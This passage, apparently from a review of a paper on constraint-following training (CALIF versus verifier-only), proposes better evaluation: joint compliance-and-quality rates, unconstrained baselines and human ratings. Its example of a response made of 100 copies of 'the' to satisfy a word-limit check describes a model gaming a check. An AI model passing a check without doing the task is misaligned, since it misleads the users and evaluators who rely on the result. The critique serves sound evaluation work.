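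Whether a response meets a word limit and whether it is useful are separate questions. Exactly 100 copies of "the" would suggest that a model can count to 100 as it writes, but would be worthless to a user who wanted a summary. Many users would prefer a good summary of 97 words, though it would fail a strict check. Passing once also doesn't show whether the model would meet the same limit if it were worded differently.

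A fuller test would report how often the same response both meets the limit and answers the request. Separate averages don't show this. If 80% of responses pass the check and 80% are good answers, anywhere from 60% to 80% could be both. Reporting this combined share for CALIF and for verifier-only training would show which produces more useful responses, since one has better quality and the other higher compliance.

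The test should also include each request without its constraint, as Yoon and colleagues did, to show what is lost when the constraint is added. Response length is easy to measure and would have revealed the fall from 485 to 152 tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. If a task has a known answer, a program can check that too. For open-ended requests, people could rate a sample of responses and write some compliant answers of their own. Ratings of those answers would show how good a response can be under each constraint, and therefore how much of a model's lower score is due to the model rather than the constraint.
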